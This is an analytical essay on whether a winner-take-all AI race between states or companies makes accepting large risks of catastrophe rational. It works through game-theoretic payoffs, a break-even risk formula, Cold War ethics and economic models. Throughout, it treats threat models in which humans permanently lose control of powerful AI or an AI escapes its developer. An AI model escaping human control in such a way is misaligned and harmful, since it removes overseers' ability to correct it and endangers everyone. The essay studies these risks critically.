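# Whether a winner-take-all AI race makes extreme risks rational, and how rivals' risk assessments affect the choice to slow down

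## The argument for racing despite the danger

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states speed up AI development mainly to be first, giving up some safety to do so. Many who favour entering such a race grant that AI could end in disaster for every party, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI. Their case for racing anyway depends on what a rival will do.

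A government may believe that very powerful AI could bring disaster and that a rival government will keep building it. Slowing down would give its engineers more time to make the AI safe, but might let the rival finish first. Continuing at the same pace protects its position but leaves the danger in place. Some people argue that continuing can be rational even when the chance of disaster is high, because the first to succeed wins everything. Companies can face the same choice, though most published versions of the argument concern the United States and China.

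Some writers make the argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Others make it about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The distinction makes little difference to the logic, which requires only that the AI be powerful enough to decide who wins the race.

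### What there is to win

A contest is winner-take-all when the first to succeed gets nearly all the benefit and the others get almost none. Most technologies are not like this. A country that adopts electricity ten years late is poorer for a while, but it survives. People think AI may be different because it could give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a lead large enough for "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the same definition.

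*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most respects, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it. With a "strategic monopoly", it would have overcome those weapons too and could do what it liked with its rivals. Only a strategic monopoly makes the race fully winner-take-all, because under subnuclear dominance the loser can still destroy the winner's cities.

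The argument also depends on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that military advantage is relative, so if the gains from superintelligence came gradually, other states could build their own and keep up, or could see the result coming and attack the project before it finished. The usual proposed cause of a sudden jump is an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and builds better AI, which does the research faster still.

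### Two games

Game theory assigns each party a payoff for each outcome, a number for how much the party values it. When the outcome of a choice is uncertain, the choice's expected value is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The table below shows two games between parties A and B, each of which either races or holds back. It lists only A's payoffs, since B's are the same with the roles exchanged. The prisoner's dilemma numbers come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and the stag hunt numbers come from Katzke and Futerman. The numbers cannot be compared between columns, and the reasoning below uses only their order within each column.

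| What happens | A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 10 |
| Only A races | 4 | 2 |
| Only B races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is A's dominant strategy because A does better by racing whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both held back. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences to explain the game to an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

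Mutual racing is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own. It is the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, but the stag hunt, which some writers call a trust dilemma, has a second one, mutual restraint. The stag hunt is named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In this game, if B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each side therefore wants to do what the other does, and restraint can last as long as each trusts the other to keep to it. Those who favour racing see a prisoner's dilemma, and much of the dispute is over whether that is the right game.

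### The argument, step by step

With "we" standing for whichever party makes the argument, it runs like this:

1. Very powerful AI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls it first will dominate everyone else.
3. A rival's victory would be nearly as bad for us as disaster.
4. The rival will not stop, whatever we do.
5. If we race, we are likely to win.
6. So racing is worth a substantial risk of disaster.

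The first four steps are close to the assumptions that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to "AGI Racing", a view they reject. They define an actor as racing when its main aim in AI development is to reach AGI first. Such an actor avoids rules that would slow its own work and tries to slow its competitors. The view assumes that AGI is technically feasible soon, that controlling it while competitors do not gives a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage, and that some other actor is racing or likely to. The standard for judging whether to race is national self-interest, not whether victory would be good for the world.

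Steps 3 and 4 are stronger than the corresponding assumptions. A rival's dominance can be a grave threat to national security without being nearly as bad as extinction, and a rival that is likely to race may still be open to persuasion. But a party that takes disaster seriously needs the stronger versions to justify racing, because it would have much less reason to gamble with everyone's survival if losing were merely bad or if the rival might well stop. A party's enmity is how much worse it thinks a rival's safe victory is than its own, on a scale from 0 (no worse) to 1 (as bad as disaster). In step 3, enmity is close to 1.

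The four assumptions imply that it matters who comes first, but not how likely any party is to win, so a party could accept them all and still expect to lose. An example from Katzke and Futerman illustrates what step 5 adds. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers a dominant China no better than loss of control. Waiting is therefore twice as likely as building to lead to the worst case, so a state that cares above all about its own survival builds.

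In this example, the United States is certain to win if it goes ahead. Suppose instead that going ahead would start a contest with China that the United States had an 80% chance of winning. To avoid the worst case, it would have to both win and keep control, and the probability of that is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The danger of racing rises from 10% to 28%, which makes waiting the better choice, even though the technology and China's intentions if left alone are the same.

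Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two arguments that proponents give for racing despite the danger. The first is that AI that acts as its developers intend (aligned AI) could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, so delay would postpone these benefits. The second is that alignment research may need more capable systems, both to study and to use as research assistants, in which case slowing AI down would slow safety work too. They reply to the second argument that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level of capability, so they can expect to have learned less by the time the next level arrives. That seems right, though it assumes that safety researchers are no more productive per month in a race than outside one.

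### Who makes the argument, and who only describes it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagines billions of automated scientists compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He cites the Gulf War, in which a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let an American-led coalition destroy the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead, compared with at least 20,000 Iraqis. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion.

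Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison supports subnuclear dominance at most. Aschenbrenner relies on conjecture for the larger claim: sensors that find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage missile launchers, and enough interceptors to stop every missile. This is the part of step 2 with the least evidence, though none of it is absurd if one grants him the billions of scientists.

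He is more persuasive on why losing might come close to disaster. Past dictatorships ended, sometimes through coups or revolts. A ruler with superintelligence could have an obedient robotic army and police force and a machine watching every citizen for dissent, and might never fall. If America and its allies lose, he writes, "we risk it all". He also doesn't expect China to stop. He predicts that once its leaders grasp what is at stake, they will build power plants faster than the United States can and steal the key algorithms from badly guarded American laboratories. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful", because if a few months' lead decides everything, either side could secretly break the agreement and win. He thinks the United States would almost certainly race "no holds barred" in a neck-and-neck contest, but he offers this as a prediction and a warning. He wants a long lead instead, partly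 because it would leave time for safety.

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the idea official advice. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-center companies and a high defense-priority rating for the supplies they need. All 12 members of the commission, which Congress set up in 2000, voted for the report. The recommendation does not mention the danger of losing control. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University Press article, also calls on the "Free World" to win the AGI race, but it acknowledges that existential risks would remain for any winner.

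The argument for racing despite the danger combines parts of two views that are held together less often than one might expect. In a taxonomy of expert views, Behrens and colleagues call them the "dominance doctrine", on which the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming superiority, and the "extinction doctrine", on which humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence. People who make the argument must believe that AI is controllable enough for the race to be worth winning, while accepting that control may fail.

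Neither Aschenbrenner nor the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says what probability of disaster would be worth accepting. Hendrycks and colleagues, who oppose a race for monopoly, do discuss such figures. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. If the choice comes down to "risk omnicide or lose", they write, some might take the gamble. Several powers gambling in this way would be playing Russian roulette with the whole world. They contrast this with an episode from the Manhattan Project, when scientists feared that the first atomic device might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. The test went ahead because calculations put the real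 risk below that limit, which a 10% risk would exceed by a factor of more than 30,000.

Compton also said, in a remark that Katzke and Futerman quote, that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance of ending mankind. So he rejected step 3 even for a rival as bad as any in modern history.

### Where the argument could fail

Critics mostly accept step 1, at least for the sake of argument. Step 2 depends on whether the winner would control its AI and keep its lead. A winning government would gain nothing if its AI escaped its control, and it would soon lose its lead if a rival stole the system.

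Step 4 depends partly on facts that do not obviously support it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, whatever American leaders say about the need to win. Acting on the step can also make it true, since a government that sees its rival racing has a new reason to race. Whether two governments could instead keep an agreement to slow down depends on the payoffs they face and on whether they agree about the size of the danger.

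Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the game's payoffs, lowering the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of its dangers and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not achieve dominance. Racing is then no longer strictly dominant, but it still never does worse than holding back, so the revised payoffs give A no positive reason for restraint. Their case depends mainly on two further claims, that racing provokes the rival and that cooperation itself has benefits. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race regardless.

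On step 5, Rendall and colleagues observe that at most one party can win, and that it might not be the United States. Two governments may each think they are likely to win, but at least one of them will not. A good chance of winning also doesn't always favour speed, because a party far enough ahead might win without racing. It is therefore an open question whether the leader or the party behind has more reason to take risks.

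The conclusion, step 6, does not specify how large a "substantial" risk is. That depends on the break-even risk, which is the probability of disaster at which racing and a stated alternative are worth the same to a party. The break-even risk depends on the party's enmity and its chance of winning.

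## How much risk a party would accept for a chance to win

If a rival is certain to build very powerful AI, three numbers determine how much risk a party should accept to compete: its enmity toward the rival, its chance of winning, and the danger if the rival builds alone.

### The break-even formula

A victory is safe if the winner keeps control of its AI. Suppose a party values its own safe victory at 1 and disaster at 0. It values its rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. If e is 0.2, for example, the rival's safe victory is worth 0.8 to the party.

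If both sides race, call the probability of disaster p, and call the party's chance of winning w, provided there is no disaster. The party gets 0 with probability p. Otherwise it gets 1 if it wins and 1 − e if it loses, which on average is w + (1 − w)(1 − e), or more simply 1 − e(1 − w). Racing is therefore worth

(1 − p)(1 − e(1 − w)).

If the party stands aside, the rival develops the AI alone, with a probability q of disaster. This is probably lower than p, because a developer without a competitor can take its time. Standing aside is worth

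(1 − q)(1 − e).

Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even risk:

p = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − e) / (1 − e(1 − w)).

Suppose a party has an enmity of 0.5 and an 80% chance of winning, and its rival's solo project carries a 5% risk. Standing aside is worth 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475. Racing would be worth 0.9 if it carried no risk. The party should race if the chance of avoiding disaster is above 0.475/0.9, or about 53%, so it accepts a risk of up to about 47%. The table gives the limits for other cases, with q still at 5%.

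| Enmity | Break-even risk with a 20% chance of winning | Break-even risk with an 80% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 88% |
| 1 | anything below 100% | anything below 100% |

The risk a party would accept depends mostly on its enmity. A party with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, so it accepts only the 5% risk it would face anyway, however likely it is to win. At an enmity of 0.1, even a party certain to win would accept at most a 14.5% risk. But enough enmity can lead even a party that is unlikely to win to accept a risk close to 100%. When enmity is small, the limit is roughly q + e × w, where q is the risk the party would face anyway, e is its enmity and w is its chance of winning, so e and w affect the limit only through their product.

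The danger of the rival's project matters most to a party with little enmity. If that danger, q, rises from 5% to 20%, the most risk a likely winner would accept rises from 13% to 27% at an enmity of 0.1, but only from 47% to 56% at an enmity of 0.5.

The formula assumes that the rival goes ahead even if the other party waits, so it does not fit the earlier example, in which China would probably build nothing if the United States waited. Racing also has a separate break-even risk when the alternative is a joint slowdown.

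A party's enmity is the highest chance of disaster it would accept in a gamble for its own safe victory, when the alternative is its rival's certain safe victory. A party with an enmity of 0.5 would accept a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of winning safely rather than live in a world that its rival safely dominated. The 47% limit is startling mainly because it assumes such extreme enmity.

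### Better dead than red

The slogan "better dead than red", which became popular in the United States in the 1950s, expresses an enmity of 1. Bertrand Russell disagreed, writing in 1958 that communist domination would be a lesser evil than human extinction.

McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, pointed out that the slogan can mean several things. It might mean only that the speaker would not find life under Soviet rule worth living, which McMahan thought an absurdly narrow basis for policy. It might also mean that destruction would be better for the speaker's whole country, but that still ignores everyone in other countries and everyone not yet born.

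McMahan also argued from liberty, the value the slogan's defenders cared about most. After a Soviet victory, people who would rather die than live under Soviet rule could still choose death, but a nuclear war would leave no such choice to people who would rather live. He thought most people in the West would rather live, since most people already under Soviet domination found their lives worth living.

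The argument is weaker against the permanent surveillance state that Leopold Aschenbrenner fears. Such a state might deny people even the choice of death, and it would last, whereas Soviet rule ended a few years after McMahan wrote. Both are good reasons to set enmity higher than a reasonable person would have set it in 1986. But enmity would reach 1 only if life under the rival were permanently no better than no life at all for nearly everyone. Someone who claims this about a particular government needs to show that it would rule the world far more cruelly than the Soviet Union ruled Poland.

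Cold War philosophers proposed ways to choose without putting numbers on these harms. Gregory Kavka's rule, as McMahan reports it, applies when people can rank the harms and the probabilities but cannot measure them. They should then choose the option least likely to lead to any disaster, whether nuclear war or Soviet domination. Kavka used the rule to defend nuclear deterrence. If we apply it to an AI race and count a rival's victory as one of the disasters, it favours racing at any risk short of certainty, because standing aside guarantees one disaster or the other. An enmity of 1 gives the same answer because, under both approaches, it makes no difference which outcome is worse.

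Kenny (2021) took the opposite view in *The Logic of Deterrence*, first published in the 1980s, arguing that nuclear devastation was so much worse than Russian domination that a country should avoid the policy leading to devastation, whatever the relative probabilities. In an AI race, disaster can happen on either path, so the natural equivalent is to choose the path where disaster is less likely. This rule gives a break-even risk equal to q, as an enmity of 0 does. It would also require a country to submit to a tyrant to cut the risk of disaster from 5.1% to 5%, which seems too much to ask.

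McMahan's own principle lies between these. He would accept a higher chance of the lesser evil in exchange for a lower chance of the much greater one, provided that the first did not rise by significantly more than the second fell. This doesn't settle the AI case either, because a party still has to estimate roughly how bad its rival's victory would be compared with disaster. Suppose the party has an 80% chance of winning a race that carries a 30% risk of disaster. Standing aside cuts the chance of disaster by 25 percentage points, from 30% to 5%, but raises the chance of a safe victory for the rival by 81 points, from 14% to 95%. Standing aside is then better only if the rival's victory is less than about 31% (25/81) as bad as disaster.

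Another Cold War argument appealed to courage, holding that if citizens should be willing to die for their country, perhaps they should also be willing to risk nuclear destruction for it. McMahan replied that people who risk their own lives may do so only because they expect others to survive, so it does not follow that they would risk everyone's life.

### Whose expected value?

The formula uses the racing party's own values, so it shows what is rational for a party that cares only about its own interests. An impartial calculation would count everyone exposed to the danger. It would use the same formula, but e would be the average enmity of all those people towards the rival.

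Counting everyone's interests equally can greatly change how much risk is acceptable. Suppose that a country with 4% of the world's population has an enmity of 0.5, and that everyone else has an enmity of 0.1 because they would live much the same life whichever power won. The average enmity is about 0.12. With an 80% chance of winning, the country would accept a 47% risk if it considered only its own interests, but the limit is 14% if everyone's interests count equally. That limit would be even lower if people in the rival country wanted their own side to win.

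A supporter of racing can reply that if a tyrannical rival's rule would be worldwide and permanent, standing aside also imposes something terrible on people who never agreed to it. This is a fair point, and if everyone else shared the country's enmity of 0.5, the impartial limit would be 47% again. But the country cannot assume that they do. McMahan thought that for many of the world's people, life under Soviet domination might be no worse than the life they already had, although he admitted that this was hard to substantiate. He asked whether it was better to be a dissident in communist Poland or in Iran under the Shah, whom the United States supported. Outsiders' stake in who wins depends on how each power would treat them, which may have little to do with how it treats its own citizens.

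A party that accepts a risk of catastrophe also imposes it on people who haven't consented. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge with a family in the back seat. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and the family would refuse. Häggström compares this with the head of an AI company deciding whether to release a more powerful model. In the company's case, the possible benefits and losses are both much larger, nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger, and the company hasn't asked the eight billion people it would put at risk. He thinks these differences give the company even more reason for restraint than the driver.

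The example has no second driver ready to take the same family over the bridge, so it leaves out the premise that matters most to someone who favours racing. Häggström does list the thought that someone else will build the AI anyway among the companies' likely motives. He says that explaining their behaviour does not excuse it, and compares that behaviour to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. This is a good criticism of companies that could help to stop a race and choose not to, but it is less convincing against a party whose restraint would change nothing.

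Häggström asks for democratic consent from voters who understand the risk, and in a later essay he suggests a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't think every person should have a veto, as a patient has over surgery, because that would forbid any project affecting many people. No government could easily get consent from a global majority during a race, but it could at least ask its own citizens.

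### Small limits and future people

Häggström uses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term "Faust parameter" for the largest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson put his own at 2%, reasoning that many other things threaten humanity and that AI might save us from them. Häggström declines to name a figure, but says his is far below the double-digit risk he thinks the world currently faces.

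He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be slightly less than half. The risks are unlikely to be independent, since a safe model is some evidence that the next one, built in a similar way, is safe too. Even so, a party that accepts its break-even risk in every round of a multi-round race takes on much more total risk than it meant to.

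Engineers usually accept far smaller risks. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. He treats the figure with some caution, since philosophers disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms. That disagreement matters less when the argument for racing is used to justify risks of 20% or 50%, because those probabilities are not tiny.

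Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Häggström cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom that 10 million billion people could live on Earth in the future. If they count as much as people alive today, the one-in-a-million risk amounts to an expected loss of 10 billion lives. Häggström considers this argument an impractical detour when the threat is to people alive today.

The break-even risk, though, depends on what future people would lose under each outcome. McMahan thought it far more important that future generations exist than that they escape Soviet domination. On that view, counting them lowers enmity, because they would lose everything in a disaster but only part of what makes life good if a rival won. But a permanent tyranny would burden all of them too, so counting them also makes it more important whether people could live worthwhile lives under the rival's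 rule.

### What wealth and longer life are worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster economic growth. The model compares using the AI with not using it and doesn't include a rival.

In the simpler of two versions, the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year it runs. Jones says he made up the risk figures for illustration. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the 10% gain in consumption outweighs the 1% chance of extinction, which it does until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption ($250,000 compared with $40,000).

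How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so society should run the AI for 40 years. This raises consumption 55-fold and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling however much people consume, so society should run the AI for only 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. When γ is 3, the total risk is 2%. If the danger is 2% a year rather than 1%, society should not use the AI at all in any of these cases, because a year of life is already worth too much.

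In the second version, society faces all the risk when it first adopts the AI. Jones calculates the largest one-time risk worth taking if the AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and also if it makes consumption infinite. He then repeats both calculations assuming that AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer life | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer life |
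|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth is hardly better than very fast growth, but longer life raises the acceptable risk several-fold. The ceiling on well-being does not limit the value of extra years of life, and those years are in the same units as the years that extinction would take away.

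Jones's cutoffs can also serve as estimates of enmity in a race for wealth. Suppose the winner gets infinite consumption while the loser carries on as if nobody had invented the AI. Jones gives death a value of zero, so the loser's enmity equals the cutoff, or 0.07 when γ is 2. A party with that enmity, an 80% chance of winning and a q of 5% would accept a risk of about 10%. If the winner also kept the longer lives for its own people, enmity would be 0.30 and the limit about 30%. Unless the benefit of extra wealth has no upper limit, a race for wealth therefore cannot justify extreme risks, and the enmity needed to justify them has to come from what a rival that won would do to the loser.

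Risk aversion has a similar effect, because a cautious party prefers a certain, tolerable outcome to a gamble. If a rival's victory would leave a country half as rich as its own victory would, and well-being were proportional to wealth, the country's enmity would be 0.5. If well-being rose only with the square root of wealth, its enmity would be 0.29, and a likely winner's limit would fall from 47% to 29%. But risk aversion is no reason to hold back for a party that sees nothing tolerable in its rival's victory.

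In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) agree with Jones about wealth and find that a planner acting for all humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction. If the planner could not eliminate the risk, it might prefer not to develop AI capable of doing all human work. The result reverses only if well-being has no ceiling. In another paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates the dollar value of avoiding the danger. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's average income. For each percentage point of risk it adds, an impartial racer would have to offer benefits on that scale to each person it endangers.

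These models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, and that taking this view could lower the cutoffs. The view has the largest effect when the model gives the distant future nearly as much weight as the present. In that case, the cutoff for infinite consumption without longer life falls from 7% to 3% at a γ of 2. If people also live longer, the cutoff rises above 90%, because the model counts the extra years that every future generation would live. Someone who cares more about humanity surviving than about the total number of years people live has no reason to accept that result.

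### What leaders stand to gain

The people who decide whether to race may have much more to gain than the people they put at risk. For example, a leader might hope to rule or to live for centuries.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they would then live about another 1,400 years on average. In that case, launching superintelligence immediately rather than never would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

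Few people would take a 97% risk. Bostrom observes that most would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, so he also tries a curved scale, on which each added year of life counts for less than the one before. But he uses a mild curvature of 0.26, which would lower the 97% threshold only to about 93%. His fuller models often favour a short delay when safety research is making progress, and he says the analysis does not by itself imply particular policies.

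In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, says nothing about consent, and ignores what people say they want. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster soon in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom does acknowledge that he considers only people alive today. He also argues that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to accept the gamble than those with long and comfortable lives ahead of them. Jones makes a similar point about poor countries, where extra income is worth more. Some people outside the leading countries and companies may therefore have a lot to gain from AI.

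Even so, the hope of a longer life is a weaker reason to race than it seems. Bostrom compares a world with superintelligence to one without it, but if a rival is certain to build it, the life-extending treatments may come anyway. A leader who wants them has a reason to race only if the rival would withhold them or take too long to develop them. A delay could matter a lot to a leader who is 80.

Power is different because only the winner gets it. A president whom the rival would imprison, or a founder who wants to direct the future, may have much higher enmity than people who would only have a different government or buy their AI from a different company if their side lost. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says that entrepreneurs who design AI may also be more willing to gamble than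 the average person. Elon Musk, who had warned about AI for years before founding an AI company, said in 2025 that even if the outcome was bad, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

The formula shows how far such a leader's interests can diverge from everyone else's. Suppose a leader has an enmity of 0.9, the country's citizens have an enmity of 0.1, and all agree on an 80% chance of winning and a 5% risk if the rival builds alone. Racing would benefit the leader at any risk up to 88%, but it would benefit the citizens only up to 13%.

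## Why a disaster that strikes everyone may deter no one

The break-even formula limits the risk a party should accept because racing is usually more dangerous than letting the rival build alone. If the danger were the same either way (p = q), a party with any enmity and any chance of winning would do better to race at every risk short of certain disaster, because standing aside would give up its chance of winning without making it any safer.

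*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models this case to explain a puzzle in finance. When an investment is costly, uncertain and irreversible, waiting is usually better, and even rivals in a winner-take-all patent race may both hold off until they know more. Yet Tan sees the United States and China speeding up their work on AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. He explains this by arguing that each would suffer the catastrophe even if the other caused it.

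### How the disaster cancels out

In the model, two parties can each deploy very powerful AI, and the game ends when one of them does. Deployment costs the first party I. With probability π the AI is safe and produces a value V, of which the second party gets a share S and the first party gets the rest. With probability 1 − π it causes a disaster that costs each of them D. The expected payoffs are:

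First party: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second party: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is in both payoffs. When a party compares going first with going second, it therefore cancels, and going first is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

D does not appear in this threshold. It does appear in a second one, above which deployment is worth its expected cost to the first party:

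V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Suppose that deployment costs 1, the winner takes everything (S = 0), the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would mean a loss of 100 for each party. The first threshold is then 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the second is 21/0.8, or 26.25. Tan calls the range between them the suicide region, where each party would rather deploy than let the other do it, even though deployment has a negative expected value. If V is 10, for example, going first is worth 8 − 20 − 1, or −13, and going second is worth −20, while both parties would get 0 if neither deployed.

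In fact, neither party would wait until V reached 10, because if one planned to deploy then, the other would do better to deploy slightly earlier. The same reasoning applies at every value of V down to 1.25. At that point the first to deploy gets 1 − 20 − 1, or −20, the same as the second, so competition has removed the whole advantage of winning but not the danger to both parties.

Making the disaster ten times worse leaves the first threshold at 1.25 and raises the second to 251.25. Tan's revised version, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (May 2026), emphasises that the suicide region widens as D grows. More of the racing then has a negative expected value, but the parties still race at the same values of V.

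In the revised version, a planner who cared about both parties would count the disaster twice, once for each party, and would wait to deploy until V reached 51.25. When V is between 26.25 and 51.25, the first party expects to gain from deploying, but the two together expect to lose.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence depends on the prospect of disaster making both sides careful. Tan argues that this logic fails for AI because a party that waits can still suffer the disaster. In his nuclear version of the model, π is the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's arsenal, and D is the attacker's loss from retaliation if the strike fails. A government that doesn't strike stays safe and gets 0, so there is no expected loss from waiting to offset the expected loss from attacking. The threshold for a first strike is therefore (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With the numbers above,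 this is 26.25, and it rises to 251.25 if war would be ten times worse.

Tan's contrast between the nuclear and AI cases depends on what he expects the rival to do. He assumes that a nuclear rival will hold back if the government does, but that an AI rival will deploy even if the developer waits. If we swapped these assumptions, a government facing a certain nuclear attack would have much more reason to strike first, while an AI developer whose restraint kept everyone safe would use the higher threshold. Tan treats the cases differently because the loser of an AI race would have no means of retaliating. But a developer that causes a disaster suffers from it too, just as a nuclear attacker suffers from retaliation, so the risk of disaster deters it unless disaster is just as likely when it waits.

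### When the size of the disaster matters

For the terms to cancel exactly, the rival must be certain to deploy if the party waits, and its AI must be just as dangerous. The model also has the rival deploy at the same moment, so that it has no extra time to make its AI safer. To see what happens otherwise, let p be the probability of disaster if the party deploys and q the probability if it waits. When the winner takes everything, deploying is better if

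V > (I + (p − q)D) / (1 − p).

D now drops out only if p and q are equal. The table shows how the threshold changes when they are not.

| Situation | Risk if the party deploys | Risk if it waits | Threshold if disaster costs 100 | Threshold if disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival deploys at once, at the same risk | 20% | 20% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Rival has a 10% chance of holding back | 20% | 18% | 3.75 | 26.25 |
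| Party's own haste adds to the danger | 25% | 20% | 8 | 68 |
| Rival takes half as long again | 20% | 9% | 15 | 139 |
| Rival is certain to hold back | 20% | 0% | 26.25 | 251.25 |

A 10% chance that the rival will hold back is enough to make the size of the disaster matter. If the disaster is bad enough, even a small difference between p and q can outweigh the prize. The figures probably understate the case for waiting, because they include no gain for a party if both hold back, even though it could still deploy a safer system later.

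The fourth row uses Tan's assumption that safety research reduces the risk by the same proportion in each equal period of time. If developers have reduced it from 100% to 20% so far, continuing for half as long again would reduce it to about 9%. A rival that no longer feared losing might well take that time. The third row reflects Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's central assumption that racing itself increases the danger, partly by giving society less time to adapt.

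Tan accepts part of this. He thinks that if reliable monitoring showed a rival could not deploy for a long time, the party ahead could ignore the competition and wait until the benefits of deploying outweighed the harms. He expects this restraint to end when one side gets close to deploying, because the other might then deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing everything.

Tan also responds to a model by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. He says that their players choose before a race starts, while his are already racing and expect the opponent to accelerate. This explains why the two models give different results. But it also means that Tan's model cannot support step 4 of the argument for racing, that the rival will not stop whatever we do, because the model assumes that step.

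### Two models in which restraint can last

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models developers who each choose how tightly to restrict their own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some unknown point they cause a disaster for everyone. If there is no disaster, the developers compete for a prize, which the stronger technology is more likely to win.

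In this model, it is always an equilibrium for every developer to be as reckless as possible. The danger depends only on the least careful developer, so a developer that tightens its restrictions while a rival stays reckless lowers its own chance of winning and makes nobody safer. Tan's cancellation holds in that situation. But there may also be more cautious equilibria, in which no developer wants to be the first to loosen its restrictions because that would endanger it too. How cautious these equilibria can be depends only on the developer that most wants to win, since the others do better by matching its restrictions than by falling behind.

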